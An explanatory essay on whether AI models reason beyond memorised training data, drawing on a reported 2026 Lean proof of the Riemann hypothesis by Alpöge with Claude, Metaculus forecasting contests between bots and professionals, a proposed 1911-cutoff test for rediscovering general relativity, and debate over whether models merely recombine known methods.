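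### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers thin out. Suppose each whole number $k$ had a probability of $1/\ln k$ of being prime. We would then expect about 78,627 primes up to a million, and there are actually 78,498, a difference of 129. If $\pi(n)$ is the number of primes up to $n$, the hypothesis amounts to the claim that

$$\left|\pi(n) - \sum_{k=2}^{n} \frac{1}{\ln k}\right| \leq C\sqrt{n}\,\ln n$$

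for some constant $C$. The error can therefore grow only a little faster than $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1,000 when $n$ is a million.

Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a large shared library of Lean mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in Lean.

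These checks show that the proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. Still, it is hard to see what Claude could have memorised. The only other candidate proof, a 940-page manuscript by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, became public on the same day, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also describes Masullo's approach as distinct from Alpöge's.

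An earlier attempt suggests the same conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about the "zeros" of a certain function. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros behave as the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. If the model had memorised a full proof, it could have given that instead of a partial result, although Alpöge may have used a different version.

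By Alpöge's own account, quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge had seen how two quite different ideas might combine in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. The argument is based on one that Stepanov used for a related problem, but a key ingredient of Stepanov's argument is hard to find for whole numbers. Alpöge says that Claude proposed imitating that ingredient with a long chain of theta lifts, a known technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum of length $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and others have not yet worked through the proof in detail, so it is too early to say how original this step was.

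Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises the human contribution and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. That may be right about this proof, which took months of expert guidance, but it applies less to the other results of that autumn. On 6 October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, and Torres cites a Quanta report that most of them came from a single prompt.

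### Questions about the future

Forecasting contests rule out memorised answers in a wide range of subjects, not only in mathematics, because nobody can train a model on the result of, say, an election that hasn't taken place. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

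Metaculus's peer scores depend on the probability that each side gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it $p$ and the bots gave it $q$, the professionals' lead on that question is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

On this scale, a lead of 20 points means $p$ is typically about 22% higher than $q$, for example 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points means $p$ is about 0.3% higher.

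A bot can forecast well without much reasoning about the particular case. If governments of a certain kind have lost four out of five confidence votes, a bot can forecast an 80% chance of defeat from the past record alone, which it may have memorised. Bots that search the web can also find betting odds, other people's forecasts and occasionally an outcome that is already public, which is a form of search-time contamination. But the professionals have access to the same news and records, so a tie with them is good evidence that the bots use such material about as well as skilled people do, though it doesn't show that they use it in the same way.

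Past records are least useful for events without precedent. Shortly before Alpöge's announcement, the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still 2035. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window. That estimate didn't account for the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed. A forecaster who had said 1% would have scored about 300 points higher on that question, using the scale above.

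### A model that stops at 1911

According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what was known in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Examiners could compare the model's answer with Einstein's theory, which would not be in the training data.

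The choice of year also lets researchers tell recall from discovery. In 1911 Einstein published a prediction that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). The full theory gives about 1.75. A model that answered 0.83 could be repeating Einstein's paper, while one that derived the higher figure would have gone beyond its training data.

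A few researchers have trained models on historical text alone. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues made a family of these called Ranke-4B, with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs as early as 1913. They used about 80 billion tokens of text, which is very little by current standards. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues discuss was trained on nearly 190 times as much. If a model of Ranke-4B's size failed to find general relativity, the cause could be a lack of ability or data. A cutoff of 1913 would also be too late for Hassabis's test, because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of the theory that year with much of the necessary mathematics.

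Leaks would be hard to prevent entirely. A scanned book may carry the wrong date, or a modern editor may have added notes. Developers would have to post-train the model to answer questions, and examples written by modern people or modern models could contain later knowledge. The question itself can also give away the central idea, as when an examiner asks whether gravity might be a form of curvature. Because of these difficulties and the shortage of old text, the proposal is for now more useful as a standard for discovery than as a practical test of frontier models.

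### Is it only recombination?

Many sceptics now accept that models reach answers nobody has written down, but object that they do it by combining known methods. The best evidence for this objection is the proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October. In the formula above, the weaker version allows the error to grow roughly as fast as $n^{7/8}$ instead of $n^{1/2}$. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it didn't, and quotes Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relied on: "The proof is a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas."

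Marcus makes a similar point about the full proof. Two days after its release, he said that, as far as he had heard, nobody had yet found a new technique in it. He also took its length of 250,000 pages as a sign that it was hardly elegant. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and that the text runs to about 60,000 pages. That is still far too long for anyone to have understood it in full, so the fact that nobody has found a new technique is so far only weak evidence that there are none.

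Critics who raise this objection accept that the answers were not memorised. Combining known methods to prove a previously unproved result already counts as reasoning beyond the training data. These critics deny that models have reached the top of the scale, which is finding a new method.

It also makes the combining sound easier than it is. Suppose a proof applies five methods in order, chosen from 1,000 known ones. There are $1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$ possible sequences. If OpenAI's 10,000 agents had each tried one sequence per second for 88 hours, they would have covered about three in a million of them. A system that succeeds must have some way of telling which combinations are promising.

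If using known techniques ruled out reasoning, most human mathematics would not count as reasoning either. After OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing conjecture. They were still reasoning, even though a model had used similar techniques first. Einstein also used existing mathematics in general relativity. His new idea was to describe gravity with a geometry of curved spaces that Riemann had introduced in the 1850s.

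A leading model has trained on far more mathematics than anyone could read, so it can connect distant fields that no single expert knows well. A combination of ideas that would be remarkable from a person may therefore take less insight from a model. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes progress that relied on breadth rather than depth. In 2025 the AI system AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems from several fields. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the project, thought that an expert in the right field could have obtained any one of these results. This breadth depends largely on memorised methods, so memory and reasoning work together here.

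The objection would be stronger if it named something that models still can't do. The ARC Prize Foundation is trying to test for this with ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will contain tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### From mathematics to other fields

Proofs are useful here because a computer can check them. Suppose a system produces a correct proof in only one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 attempts, it has about a 99.3% chance of producing at least one. A checker can pick out the correct proof automatically, so nobody has to search 5,000 attempts for the five or so that are right. Developers can also use the checker in training, by rewarding the model for proofs that pass.

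Marcus argues from this that the results may not carry over to fields such as medicine, biology or business. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of mathematics, and most fields have nothing like them. Marcus compares the proof with IBM's Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a triumph of specialised brute force that led to little else. Buckmaster had made the same comparison in September, but to show how much the moment mattered. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes him as calling the Navier–Stokes proof "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

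The comparison with Deep Blue is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problems and also learned the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Not every mathematical result depended on Lean, either. OpenAI's model wrote its solution to the unit distance problem in ordinary mathematical prose, and others translated it afterwards.

Marcus's point about checking is better supported. The ARC Prize Foundation likewise says that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a field and exact feedback on their answers. The games also provide exact feedback, since the player finds out whether a level is complete. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, draws a very different conclusion from almost the same premise. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything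 you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself.

So the disagreement is largely about how much can be tested. Programming is almost as easy to test as mathematics, although the faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro show that its checks are less reliable. Forecasts also have a clear result, but only after weeks or months. The bots have still caught up with professionals, which is some evidence that fast, exact checking is not essential. A trial of a new medical treatment may take years and still leave doubt, and a model's success with proofs is a much weaker guide to how well it would do with treatments.
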